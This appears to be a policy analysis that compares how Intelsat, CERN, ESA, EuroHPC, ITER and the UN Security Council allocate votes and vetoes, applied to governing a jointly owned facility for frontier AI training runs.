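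### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's work-in-progress proposal for an Intelsat-style project would give the United States 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders a combined 15 per cent. It would reserve another 10 per cent for countries in good standing, meaning those that do not train frontier models without permission, and let later members buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be proportional to equity, but companies that bought shares would get no votes.

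Most decisions would take a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions would take two-thirds of the votes. The summary of the proposal also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine that Forethought suggests, but the draft treaty in the appendix does not. If shares without votes are excluded from the total, and the reserved 10 per cent carries none, the American share of the vote would reach two-thirds (52 ÷ 78) once companies had bought only 12 of the 23 points. The United States could then take major decisions alone under the draft treaty, but would still need five other founders under the summary.

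The list of major decisions covers which company builds the AI, limits on the values and behaviour its developers may aim for, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), amendments, and enforcement. It does not include starting a training run or approving members' runs above 10^27 FLOP outside the project, which would need the organisation's permission. Under the current draft, both would seem to be ordinary decisions, so the United States could approve its own runs and refuse everyone else's.

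A requirement that AI development follow a responsible scaling policy would soften this. Such a policy ties stronger safety measures to more capable models, and two-thirds of the votes would have to approve it. Other members could use it to demand tests before any large run. But a simple majority would still decide whether a particular run meets the policy, unless the partners add that decision to the list. The 1964 agreement had the same gap between setting general standards for earth stations and approving individual ones.

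If A had 52 per cent in the model facility, it could start its dangerous run without an ally, and the others could not vote to stop it. If starting a run were added to the list of major decisions, the United States would need support to begin, but its 52 per cent would still block any order to stop, whether that took a simple majority or two-thirds. Forethought would give the leaders of all the founding states access to kill switches in the data centres, which is a safeguard outside the voting rules.

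The argument for accepting American control is that the United States would not join otherwise, and that the likely alternative is American domination without any allied votes. Intelsat's history supports the first claim. It also shows that control can be temporary, since the 1964 agreement committed its members to negotiate a permanent one, and the American share of the vote fell nine years later. By then, though, the committee had chosen the type of satellite and the system covered the globe. Forethought notes that the United States was willing to give up later influence for control over those early choices. Its draft treaty for AGI could postpone the permanent arrangements until five years after the first AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first. The allies would thus gain their stronger votes after the training runs they had most reason to worry about.

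### Votes for the heaviest user

Intelsat tied members' votes to their use of the system because use also determined what they paid. This was reasonable for telephone calls, because the heaviest user wanted cheap and reliable circuits, as the others did, and a call from New York to London did no harm to Japan. In a shared computing facility, the heaviest user is likely to be the partner with the most training runs to submit, so tying votes to use would give that partner the most votes on whether to approve its own runs.

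The effect can build on itself. Suppose A's approved runs raise its share of machine time from 40 to 50 per cent and the others shrink in proportion. B's share falls to 20.8 per cent, but A and B together now have 70.8 per cent and can approve A's next run without anyone else. Under Intelsat's cap, A would keep 40 per cent of the votes and each of the other four would receive 2.5 points of the excess. A and B would then have 63.3 per cent, short of two-thirds, so A would still need a second ally. The cap would stop A's growing use from adding to its votes, but A would pay for half the facility while holding only 40 per cent of the votes.

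JAXA's copy of Article IX contains a more precise remedy. Only some kinds of traffic counted towards votes, chiefly international calls and domestic calls that crossed foreign territory or the high seas. A member that used the satellites for other domestic calls paid for them through a larger investment share but gained no votes on the board. The partners in a facility could likewise count only routine work towards votes and exclude the large training runs that need approval. They could also weight votes by contribution instead of use, as the fusion project ITER does, although a rich applicant would still have a large vote.

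Intelsat let members vote on matters in which they had a stake. The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company, held the American quota and also managed the system for a fee. That fee is one of the fourteen listed matters in the UK Foreign Office text, so Comsat could vote on it but needed 12.5 points from other members to have it approved.

Barring the applicant from voting on its own run would be stricter, but it can create a new veto. If A were barred and approval required two-thirds of the remaining 60 per cent, A would need 40 points from the others. C, D and E together have 35, so the run could not pass without B, which could demand concessions for its vote. Also allowing any three of the other four partners to approve the run would remove B's veto.

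## How do CERN, ESA and Europe's shared supercomputers decide what runs?

CERN (Europe's particle physics laboratory) and the European Space Agency (ESA) give each member state one vote, however much it pays, so no member has the advantage that Intelsat gave its heaviest user. But neither governing council normally votes on individual experiments or spacecraft. CERN's managers choose its experiments, and a committee of state delegates chooses ESA's science missions. On the supercomputers that European states own jointly, the host country controls half or more of the machine time, and its partners have no vote on the individual jobs it runs.

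### One state, one vote at CERN

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the member states present and voting. A new programme, such as building an accelerator, needs two-thirds of all member states. Abstaining or staying away therefore has the same effect as voting against a new programme, but isn't counted in an ordinary vote. With five members, a new programme would need four votes, while an ordinary decision could pass by two votes to one if only three members, the quorum, were present.

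When a decision that directly concerns a programme needs the agreement of two-thirds of all members, the majority must also include two-thirds of the states taking part in that programme. This protects the states that pay for a programme from those that don't. In the model facility, the rule could protect the wrong party. If only A and B took part in a run, both would have to agree to reach two-thirds, so A could block any change that the other four wanted.

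Admitting a member or amending the convention requires a unanimous vote. A single state can also veto a few changes to the terms on which it agreed to pay. For instance, two-thirds of the members can cap the share of a programme's cost that any one state bears, but any participating state can veto a later change to that cap. These vetoes protect national budgets, and none of them lets a state stop an experiment it thinks is dangerous.

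At CERN, a state loses its vote once its unpaid contributions exceed what it owes for the current and previous years combined, unless two-thirds of the members accept that it fell behind for reasons beyond its control. Under this rule, a partner that withheld its money to protest a training run would in time lose the vote it needed to oppose it. ESA sets the limit at one year's contributions and doesn't count states without a vote when it calculates majorities. If D lost its vote under ESA's rule, a two-thirds majority would be three of the remaining four partners, so A would need two allies instead of three.

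CERN's (2023) rules of procedure let the Council require consensus for decisions of major importance. Consensus means general support without a vote and with no member state voicing an objection, so every member has a veto. The Council has used consensus to admit associate members. The rules also let the Finance Committee delay proposals that need its support. If the committee declines to support a proposal, it goes back for revision or further study, and the Council can vote on it without the committee's support only after the committee has declined a second time.

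CERN's convention also settles some disputes in advance by excluding work for military requirements and requiring the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. The owners of an AI facility could not easily copy either rule, because the same model may have civilian and military uses, and publishing a dangerous model would let more people misuse it.

### How SHiP got its beam

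SHiP, an experiment that will search for particles that barely interact with ordinary matter, shows who decides what CERN's machines do. Physicists first proposed it in 2013. By 2023, it was competing with a pair of experiments, HIKE and SHADOWS, for the same underground hall and intense proton beam. The SHiP Collaboration's *BDF/SHiP at the ECN3 high-intensity beam facility* (2023) presented the case for SHiP to the committee that reviews experiments on the accelerator that supplies the beam.

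That committee and the Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the Council, reviewed both options. According to CERN's *A clear sign for mark matter searches*, they found both scientifically excellent and technically feasible, and the Research Board chose SHiP on 6 March 2024. KIT, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, dates the board's formal approval to 18 September. CERN's research director, Joachim Mnich, told the magazine CERN Courier that the committees had ranked the rivals equally and that SHiP was "a strategic choice for CERN" (*SHiP to chart hidden sector*, 2024).

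CERN's Research Board has made the final decisions on experiments since 1976, according to CERN's history of its committees. CERN's *Membership Criteria* lists about twenty members, including the Director-General, other directors, heads of department and the chairs of three experiment committees. The head of the health and safety unit also has a seat, but no delegate of a member state does. The states have an earlier and broader influence because they approve programmes and budgets, and two-thirds of all member states can appoint or dismiss the Director-General.

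Delegating the decision this way makes it hard for a state to demand something in return for its consent, because no state has a vote on the experiment. A board that examines evidence could also distinguish an objection raised to gain bargaining power from a warning that only one state raises, if D can show it the evidence and the board does not favour the applicant. At CERN, the Director-General chairs the Research Board, and according to CERN's *Types of Members*, the research director appoints the chairs of most of the other committees. Managers who want an active laboratory therefore choose many of the people who advise them on what to run.

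### The review of the Large Hadron Collider

This arrangement faced its hardest test before CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, started up in September 2008. Critics warned that its collisions might destroy the Earth. They feared it could create microscopic black holes that would grow by swallowing matter, or strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Some opponents went to court in the United States and Europe, without success.

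CERN asked five physicists, four of whom worked at CERN, to examine the claims as the LHC Safety Assessment Group. They concluded in 2008 that the collisions were safe, chiefly because cosmic rays had been producing collisions of at least equal energy on the Earth and other bodies for billions of years. Critics objected that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might move slowly enough to stay. Physicists replied that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to trap the fast-moving black holes made by cosmic rays, and have survived. The Scientific Policy Committee, made up of scientists from outside CERN, then reviewed and endorsed the report.

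CERN, which wanted to run the machine, appointed the first reviewers, and a committee that advises the member states carried out the second review. The first step looks like a weak safeguard, but this mattered less because the main argument rested on published physics and astronomy that any physicist, inside or outside CERN, could check. A training run has no counterpart in nature, and most of the evidence about a new model comes from its developer. An AI facility would therefore have more reason than CERN to let someone other than the applicant or the managers choose the reviewers, and to give those reviewers access to the model.

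*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. National representatives would sit on its board, with votes partly weighted by investment, and major decisions would require a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint a separate group of independent experts to advise it on scaling up and releasing models and to audit the laboratory's safety rules. These experts would not answer to the laboratory's director.

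The biggest difference from CERN is that the states' representatives would approve significant decisions on scaling and release, while managers would handle daily work. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that AI is already so political that a board of apparently neutral scientists would only invite covert influence. They also worry that states with too much say over funding would favour projects that benefit their own industries. They would therefore limit the states to a few high-stakes decisions. That fits a facility with a handful of large runs a year, but the proposal doesn't specify the size of the supermajority or the threshold at which scaling becomes significant.

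### ESA's two kinds of programme

ESA's founding treaty, the *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (1975, UN Treaty Series), divides the agency's work into mandatory activities, which every member pays for, and optional programmes, which members may decline to join. Most of the voting rules depend on this division. Mandatory activities include technological research, studies of future projects and a scientific programme of satellites.

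| Decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Approve mandatory activities | majority of all members |
| Change that approval | two-thirds of all members |
| Set the five-year level of resources for mandatory activities | unanimity |
| Accept an optional programme | majority of all members |
| Start a new phase of an optional programme | two-thirds of participants, paying two-thirds of contributions |
| End an optional programme | two-thirds of participants, paying two-thirds of contributions |
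| Set rules for sending technology outside the member states | two-thirds of all members |

Changing a mandatory activity takes more votes than approving it. With five members, three could approve an activity, but four would have to agree to alter it. This makes sense for a satellite that takes ten years to build, because the project would suffer if a slim majority could cancel it after every election. Using the same rule for training runs would be a serious mistake, because A could start a run with two allies and keep it going with just one of them after the other changed its mind.

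ESA's rules of procedure add to this stability by barring requests to reconsider a proposal for twelve months after the Council accepts or rejects it, unless the majority needed for the original decision agrees. A shared facility would benefit from a similar rule for rejected runs. Without one, a developer could resubmit an unchanged run until the partners approved it by mistake. The rule should not apply to approved runs, since a new test result may be a good reason to reopen an approval the following week.

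Because decisions on resources must be unanimous, a member with no objection to the science programme can still refuse to agree to its funding until the others offer something. Members set a new five-year level of resources towards the end of the third year of the old one. This reduces the pressure, because the old level still has about two years to run if they fail to agree.

ESA's Science Programme Committee chooses the science missions. The convention requires the Council to refer all matters concerning the scientific programme to this committee and to let it decide, within the resources and annual budget that the Council has set. The committee is a smaller political body made up of delegates of the member states, whereas CERN delegates such decisions to managers.

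The committee approved LISA, a set of three spacecraft that will detect gravitational waves, in stages. In 2013 it chose gravitational waves as the theme of a future large mission. In June 2017 it selected LISA, which committed ESA to studying the mission in detail. In January 2024, when the design was mature enough to build, it adopted the mission, allowing construction to start. A computing facility could also approve a large training run in stages. The partners might first approve a plan and a small trial run, then vote again on the full run after seeing the results.

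### How opting out works

Annex III of the ESA convention sets the rules for optional programmes. Once a majority of all member states has accepted a programme, any state has three months to declare that it is not interested. The others then sign a declaration setting out the phases, timetable, budget and each participant's share. A state that has opted out pays nothing towards the programme and has no vote on matters that concern only that programme.

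Participants can leave if costs overrun by more than 20 per cent. If too few support a new phase, those who want to continue may work out a way to do so and report to the Council, which takes any measures needed. A state that leaves keeps the rights it has acquired but must still pay its share of spending already approved for the current phase.

These rules help the agency go ahead with programmes because they leave a reluctant member with little bargaining power. If D objects to a new rocket in the hope of being paid, the other four can build it without D and lose only its 12 per cent of the money. A state that intends to opt out also loses nothing by voting to accept a programme, and it may do so to please a neighbour or to win support for a project of its own. An acceptance vote is therefore weak evidence that most members think a programme is wise.

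Under another article of the convention, the agency must make its facilities available for a member's own programmes if the member asks and covers the cost, as long as the agency's own work does not suffer. The Council sets the practical arrangements by a two-thirds majority of all members, and the convention does not require it to judge the project's merits. If a computing facility copied this article, A could lose the vote on its dangerous run as a joint programme and then claim machine time to carry it out alone. The other partners might refuse to agree on practical arrangements, but they would have a stronger case if the treaty let them refuse the run itself.

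### Machine time on EuroHPC

The nearest existing case of computing power owned by several states is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, through which the EU and European countries buy supercomputers. The regulation that the European Union adopted in 2021 names 29 participating states and allows for four more on conditions. The EU casts half of all the votes as a single block, so nothing passes without it. The method for dividing the other half among the states depends on the decision:

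- For general matters, such as the conditions for using the EU's machine time, the states have equal votes, and the EU needs the support of at least half of them.
- For choosing host sites and planning purchases, the EU needs at least 55 per cent of the participating EU countries, with at least 65 per cent of those countries' population.
- For tenders, and for selling or scrapping a machine, the states' votes depend on how much each has paid towards that machine, and a decision takes 75 per cent of all votes.

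The last of these methods can give a host a veto that the regulation does not mention. A state that has paid more than half of the states' share holds more than 25 per cent of all votes, which is enough to block a decision. If one host has paid the states' entire share, it and the EU each hold 50 per cent, so either can block a decision.

None of these votes decides whether a particular computing job may run. On the most powerful machines, the EU's share of machine time equals its share of the cost, up to half. On mid-range machines, the limit is 35 per cent. The rest goes to the host country, or to the countries that host the machine together, which divide it among themselves. EuroHPC's board can set general conditions for using the machines, but its detailed allocation rules cover only the EU's time.

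Researchers apply for the EU's share of computing time through calls that are always open, and peer review is the guiding principle for publicly funded research. The board decides how that review works and can write separate rules for projects it considers strategic. The executive director must grant direct access when the EU requests it for emergencies or for work it considers essential to its security and defence. Work with military uses may therefore run with less outside review than a climate model.

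In 2024 EuroHPC began to add "AI factories", supercomputing centres with chips suited to AI, which the EU expected to produce mainly mid-sized models. In April 2025 the European Commission announced a plan for larger "AI gigafactories". The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) gave that plan a legal basis and provides for gigafactories that can train and run very large models. In the regulation, the Council expects frontier models to need at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI factories have.

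Private money changes who controls such a site. The EU may pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and one or more states must at least match its contribution. A consortium, which may include companies, pays the rest and the running costs. If the EU pays the full 17 per cent and the states match it exactly, the EU and the states together get 34 per cent of the machine time. The consortium gets the other 66 per cent and has considerable freedom to manage it.

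The public funders can veto three kinds of decision. Each gigafactory must have a public body made up of the Commission and the states that fund the site. The consortium needs this body's approval before it makes major changes to the site's ownership or finances, significantly changes the site's strategic purpose, or sells access to organisations from outside the EU that might threaten the Union's interests or security. A European company that wants to train a dangerous model would not obviously trigger any of these rules. The contract for each site must also give the EU some means of scrutiny and control to protect its interests. The funders could use that clause to demand a say over large runs, but the regulation does not require them to.

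Some of the new rules make access easier. The EU may give free machine time to European projects that develop open frontier models. It would choose the projects through an open competition, and the models would be made widely available. This is the closest EuroHPC's rules come to selecting a frontier training run, and they include no safety test for it, although the EU regulates AI models separately under its AI Act. The 2021 regulation also included a statement that use of the machines should focus on civilian applications, which the Council of the European Union left out of the 2026 replacement.

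### The four requests

The table applies each set of rules to the model facility. It assumes that all five partners take part in every programme and pay contributions in proportion to their voting shares. It also assumes that stopping a run counts as changing a programme at CERN or in ESA's mandatory work, and as ending one in ESA's optional work. The EuroHPC row assumes that the partner that wants the run uses its own machine time.

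| Rule | Host's dangerous run | Bargaining objection | Lone warning | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result wanted | refused | approved | held back | stopped |
| CERN, new programme | refused | approved | approved | stopped |
| ESA, mandatory programme | refused | approved | approved | stopped |
| ESA, optional programme | refused | approved | approved | not stopped |
| EuroHPC, partner's own machine time | starts without a vote | starts without a vote | starts without a vote | not stopped |

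CERN's rule performs as well as the adapted Intelsat rule and is simpler. A needs three allies to start a run, and the other four members can stop one without A, but only if all four vote to stop it. If E abstained, the vote would fail, because CERN requires two-thirds of all members, not just of those voting.

Under ESA's rules for optional programmes, B, C, D and E could not force an emergency stop. Ending a programme takes two-thirds of the participants and two-thirds of the contributions, and these four of the five participants pay only 60 per cent. They would have a better chance at the end of a phase, when A would need their votes to begin the next one. Short phases would therefore make the run safer, but only if the computing facility dropped ESA's exception that lets supporters of a phase that is voted down try to continue by themselves.

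EuroHPC's division of machine time does worst because it lets each partner decide about its own runs. This prevents holdouts completely, since D has no vote to sell, but rival states that set up a facility to monitor each other's training runs would lose the main thing they wanted from it. European states can accept the arrangement because they are allies, share many laws and use the machines largely for research.

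A council that needs ten days to meet would also be too slow to make an emergency stop when a model is behaving dangerously. At CERN, the President or five member states can call an extraordinary session, normally with ten days' notice, though the President can waive this in extreme urgency. CERN's Director-General and staff may not take instructions from any government, and A could not have the Director-General dismissed without the votes of three other partners. An operator with the same protection, and with standing authority to pause a run, would be a better safeguard because it could act within minutes and leave the council to decide whether the run should resume.

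### Why opting out does not protect D

Opting out works at ESA because members mainly risk money in a programme. If Denmark declines to help pay for a rocket and the rocket fails, Denmark loses nothing. But an AI model that helps people make biological weapons, or that escapes its operators' control, could harm members whether or not they helped pay for its training run.

If D opted out, it would also lose its vote on the run, which would weaken the other partners who share its doubts. Suppose D has warned against a run and B comes to agree before the second phase. If D is still a participant, only A, C and E support the new phase. They are three of five participants with 63 per cent of the contributions, short of two-thirds on both counts. If D has opted out, they are three of four participants with about 72 per cent of the remaining contributions (63 out of 88), so the second phase goes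 ahead despite B's opposition.

ESA takes away a state's vote only on matters that concern "exclusively" a programme it has not joined, and CERN lets a state vote on some matters in a programme it has not joined if they directly affect one it has. The owners of an AI facility could adapt these rules by stating in their treaty that the safety of a large run always concerns every partner. D could then refuse to pay for a run, and give up its share of the results, but keep its vote on whether the run starts, continues or stops.

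That would preserve the main benefit of opting out, because D still could not delay a harmless run by withholding its money. But the other four could still outvote a member that was alone in raising a warning.

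## How do rival powers decide together in ITER?

The members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France, trust each other much less than the members of CERN or ESA do. The United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea and the European Union (through Euratom, its atomic energy community) govern it through one council. Every member can veto changes to the terms of the partnership, but no single member can veto the yearly programme of work. The host also has a veto on matters of safety. The seven have continued to work together since Russia invaded Ukraine. In a computing facility, though, the same rules could leave the other partners unable to stop the host from running a dangerous workload.

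### What needs everyone's consent

Article 6 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) lists the council's powers in 26 items and requires unanimity for 12 of them. Most of the 12 concern the terms on which members joined. They include the total budget, cost sharing, new members, amendments, loans, and the choice of director-general. The council must also be unanimous when it sets its rules of procedure and the weight of each member's vote.

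On everything else, members must use their "best efforts" to reach consensus, and they vote only if that fails. This includes the annual budget, the annual programme, senior appointments and technical documents. The council also needs the consent of the members concerned before it moves a manufacturing job between members or sets up a project office on a member's territory.

A member can therefore veto the total budget but not the budget for a single year. Under draft financial rules from April 2006, if an annual budget was late, staff could still commit a quarter of the previous year's amount, plus a twelfth for each month that passed. A member that prolonged the budget talks would slow new contracts without halting the project.

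The last item on the unanimity list covers waivers of legal immunity and "such other powers as may be necessary" for ITER's work. A power that the drafters did not list may therefore need unanimity. Under Forethought's draft treaty for AGI, by contrast, a simple majority decides anything not on its list of major decisions. If a computing facility copied Article 6 without mentioning training runs, D could argue that each run needed everyone's consent, and A could reply that runs were part of the annual programme.

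### Votes and payments

The agreement requires voting weights to reflect contributions but leaves the figures to the council's rules of procedure. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) includes the negotiators' draft of those rules, with one set of voting weights for building the reactor and another for operating it.

| Member | Share of construction cost | Votes during construction | Share of operating cost | Votes during operation |
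|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 45.5% | 3 | 34% | 6 |
| Japan, United States (each) | 9.1% | 1 | 13% | 3 |
| China, India, Russia, South Korea (each) | 9.1% | 1 | 10% | 2 |
| Needed to pass | | 6 of 9 | | 11 of 20, from at least four members |

Under the draft, the EU has a third of the votes during construction and 30 per cent during operation. It has no veto during construction, because the other six members together have exactly the six votes needed to pass a decision. Forethought puts the EU's share of the votes at 45 per cent, but that is its share of the construction cost.

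During construction, the EU, which hosts ITER, needs three allies to pass a decision and only one to block it. During operation, it needs two allies to block a decision. It still needs three to pass one, because the EU, Japan and the United States have 12 votes between them but are one member short.

The draft also lets the council decide by letter between meetings. If a member does not reply within 30 days, the others may assume its consent, provided the council's secretary has confirmed that the member received the proposal. Matters that need unanimity require written consent from every member. A computing facility could use assumed consent for small jobs, but this would be reckless for a large run whose safety case might take a government more than a month to study.

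### The host's veto on safety

Article 14 obliges ITER to obey the host state's laws on health, nuclear safety, radiation, licensing, the environment and protection from "acts of malevolence". Any council decision related to that article needs the usual votes and the agreement of Euratom, which is the "host party" even though the host state is France. There is a good case for giving the host a special say, because an accident would harm people near the site first, and France must take over the reactor and dismantle it when the experiments end.

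This veto covers only safety, so Euratom cannot use it to reject a budget it dislikes unless it can present the objection as one about safety. The agreement names no one to decide whether an objection qualifies. The dispute would probably start as a point of order. Under the draft rules, the chair decides points of order, and the members can overturn the decision, by weighted vote if necessary. A lasting dispute would go to mediation for up to 90 days, and to arbitration only if both sides agreed.

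The negotiators guarded against the host inventing new safety requirements to put pressure on the other members. If French authorities significantly change their regulations after ITER first applies for its licence, the EU has to cover any material increase in construction costs, unless the change follows international standards. The clause offers no compensation for delays under existing law.

The other six members have no such veto. If Japan alone believed an experiment was unsafe, it could vote against the experiment and lose, as D would in the lone warning case.

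### What Japan received for giving up the site

The members' hardest decision came before the agreement existed. By December 2003 the negotiators were deadlocked between Cadarache and Rokkasho in Japan. They settled on Cadarache in Moscow on 28 June 2005, after Europe and Japan had worked out what the loser would get. According to the European Commission, Japan's compensation had four parts:

- a joint research programme in Japan, to which Europe and Japan would each contribute €339 million;
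- European support for a Japanese candidate as director-general;
- manufacturing work worth about 10 per cent of the construction cost, which Europe would pay for and Japanese suppliers would carry out;
- more staff posts than Japan's share of the cost would justify.

The manufacturing work alone came to about $360 million in 1989 prices, which ITER uses for its accounts. It left Japan responsible for about 16 per cent of the reactor's parts by value, twice the share of any other member except the EU.

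Japan wanted the reactor and had a site to offer, so it was not strictly a holdout. But it wanted something in return for its consent, and Europe gave it mostly contracts, posts and research money. The partners in a computing facility could offer machine time. Canada, one of the first four negotiating parties, had much less leverage, and the others carried on after it withdrew in December 2003.

The negotiation over ITER's site took eighteen months and happened once. If every large run needed unanimous approval, D could start a similar negotiation several times a year. Whether the others would make concessions would depend on how badly they wanted the run and how long they could wait.

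### The French regulator's refusal

French nuclear law uses "hold points", stages that an operator may not pass without the regulator's permission. *Tokamak assembly hold point*, written for ITER by the head of its safety department (Perrier, 2022), describes them as a customary part of licensing. In November 2013 the regulator, ASN, set one at the start of assembly for the tokamak, the ring-shaped machine in which fusion takes place. ITER asked for permission in February 2021, and ASN (2022) refused in a letter dated 25 January 2022.

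The letter lists seven problems, all technical. ITER's radiation maps did not show that it could limit workers' exposure. It had not finished designing the shielding, whose weight the structure under the reactor would have to carry. Its model of the building left out known defects, including places where the base slab had come away from its earthquake bearings. The first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot gas, had the wrong dimensions, so ITER could not be sure it could weld them properly. ASN asked ITER not to do anything to those sections that would be hard to reverse, and advised it to review the design thoroughly, with outside help, before applying again.

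ITER aimed to give the main answers by the middle of 2022, NucNet reported, but the repairs took far longer. In 2023 it lifted out the one module already in the reactor pit. Assembly has since resumed. Workers had installed six of the nine modules by July 2026, almost six months ahead of the revised schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They installed the seventh in late November, and Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) gives the second quarter of 2027 as the latest date for the last two.

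ASN, a French agency, stopped the assembly even though all seven members and France, the host state, wanted the reactor. The council had not voted for this refusal and could not lawfully have overturned it. The work needed ASN's permission to begin, so ASN did not have to persuade anyone to act. It had also examined the design in detail and set out its objections in terms that other engineers could check. Unlike D, ASN had no share of ITER's contracts or machine time that it could increase by objecting.

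### Working with Russia after 2022

The other members could not legally expel Russia when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. "There is no provision for expulsion of a member state," a White House spokesperson told Ambrose, writing for the American Physical Society. The EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, confirmed in July 2025 that Russia had to stay, according to Leave Russia's *international thermonuclear experimental reactor*. Any member except the host has been free to withdraw since October 2017, but it would still owe its share of the construction cost.

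Russia therefore kept its vote and its veto over the twelve unanimous matters. The council still agreed on some of them. In September 2022, for example, it appointed Pietro Barabaschi as director-general, which required both Russia and the United States to agree.

The members also had a practical reason to keep Russia in the project. Russia had built a 200-tonne ring-shaped magnet for the top of the tokamak, and a Russian ITER scientist said the machine would not work without it. Euronews (2022) reported that the ship carrying the magnet was due to leave in May 2022 but sailed in November because Europe had closed its ports to Russian vessels. A partner that makes a part nobody else can supply has leverage over the project, whatever its share of the votes. In a computing facility, the chip maker would have the same leverage.

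Critics think the harm of keeping Russia in ITER outweighs the benefit. European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026) calls ITER a sanctions exception for Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, and objects that Russia's role as a supplier has grown during the war. Russia expects to gain more influence, and the head of Moscow's Kurchatov Institute said Russian representatives will take several management posts at Cadarache, according to *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

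ITER is the best evidence that rivals can run one machine together even while some of them are arming another member's opponent in a war. It is weaker evidence for shared AI compute, because members publish ITER's scientific results and nobody expects the reactor to give one of them a military advantage within months.

### Where the delays came from

The ITER agreement came into force in October 2007 with a 35-year life. Its negotiators planned ten years of construction, twenty of operation and five of deactivation. Under a 2016 schedule, ITER was to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion occurs, by December 2025. In 2024, ITER's managers presented a plan to start research in 2034 and experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for large-scale fusion, in 2039. ITER reports that Alain Bécoulet, one of its deputy heads, told an audience in Russia that the project had kept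 to its updated schedule since the beginning of 2024.

Costs have risen too. Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* that in October 2025 the EU's auditors put Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion, an increase of €4.2 billion. The total for all seven members is hard to calculate because more than 80 per cent of the construction resources come as parts and staff, and each member pays the actual cost of what it supplies.

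The faults that ASN listed were engineering problems, and sanctions caused the magnet's six-month wait. Neither involved a council vote. But an independent management assessment in 2013 criticised how ITER was organised, including poor coordination between the central staff and the members' own agencies. The founding agreement helps to explain that problem. To give every member a share of the industrial work, the negotiators divided the reactor into about 90 packages, and they split the superconducting cable for one set of magnets among six members. This division helped secure broad agreement but made the reactor harder to build, which is a separate problem from members vetoing decisions.

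The unanimity rule may make it hard to extend the ITER agreement. The agreement expires in October 2042 and sets aside its last five years for deactivation, unless France accepts a shorter period. On that timetable the experiments would end in 2037, two years before the deuterium-tritium work is due to start. The council can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but it must decide unanimously and by October 2036, six years before the agreement expires. Each member, including Russia, could then ask for something in return for allowing the deuterium-tritium experiments they built the reactor to run.

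### The four requests

The first test assumes that the model facility's partners must approve runs unanimously. The second uses the weighted vote that ITER's draft sets for operation, scaled to five partners, so a run needs 55 per cent of the votes, cast by at least three partners. The last row adds the host's veto over safety decisions.

| Rule | Host's dangerous run | Bargaining objection | Lone warning | Emergency stop |
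|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result wanted | refused | approved | held back | stopped |
| Unanimity | refused | refused | held back | not stopped |
| Weighted vote | refused | approved | approved | stopped |
| Weighted vote with host's safety veto | refused | approved | approved | not stopped |

Unanimity is the first rule from an existing organisation that would let D block a run on its warning alone. It also lets D block the harmless run until the others pay, and lets A continue its own run against everyone else's wishes, because an order to stop needs A's consent too.

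The weighted vote gives the right result in three of the four cases, but the emergency stop passes narrowly, with 60 per cent of the vote from B, C, D and E. If even E abstained, support would drop to 52 per cent and the stop would fail. It would also fail under ITER's two-thirds threshold for construction, because A holds more than a third of the votes.

Adding the host's safety veto makes the rule worse, because an order to stop a dangerous run is a decision about safety and A, as host, would have to agree to it. ITER's drafters could assume that the host would be the most cautious member, since its own population lives beside the reactor. That assumption fails when the host is the one taking the risk. A might want the model badly enough to accept the danger, and the harm could spread beyond A's borders.

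The partners could keep the useful part of the veto by letting A refuse to start a run on its soil but not refuse to stop one. A could still cite safety to block a harmless run by B, so the partners would need someone else to check A's reasons. A regulator like ASN could do that, and could also refuse A's own runs, if it were independent of A's government. France let its regulator delay a research reactor, but a government that saw a training run as vital to its security would be much less likely to allow a delay. That is a reason for the partners to appoint the regulator jointly.

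## What does the Security Council veto protect, and at what cost?

ITER gives each of its seven members a veto over the terms of their partnership. On the UN Security Council, only the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have a veto, but it covers nearly every substantive decision, including sanctions and the use of force. The General Assembly, which includes all UN members, elects the other ten members to two-year terms. The strongest partners in a shared computing facility might demand a veto as a condition of joining. Each could then block a rival's dangerous run, but could also block any decision to stop its own.

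### Nine votes and no objection from five

Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Voting System*, gives each Security Council member one vote. Procedural decisions need any nine votes. All others need nine "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so the five permanent members need votes from at least four elected members. Any seven members can block a proposal by not voting for it. According to Forethought, the permanent members insisted on the veto and everyone else insisted on the supermajority.

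The Banzhaf index, used above for Intelsat, roughly measures the difference in power between permanent and elected members. If every member votes yes or no, a winning combination must contain all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. There are 848 such combinations, and each permanent member is decisive in all of them. An elected member is decisive in only 84, where exactly three of the other nine elected members have joined the five permanent ones.

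The Council does not treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto, although the article's phrase "concurring votes", read literally, would make it one. A United Nations study of the Council's early practice lists permanent members that chose to abstain, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted that a voluntary abstention does not block a decision. Absence does not block one either. In 1950, while the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council, the other members called on states to help defend South Korea.

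A permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision, as voters can under the rule that Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe studied. Security Council Report, a non-profit organisation that follows the Council, notes in *Living with the Veto* (2026) that China has abstained on many subjects where Russia vetoed alone.

### Disputes over when the veto applies

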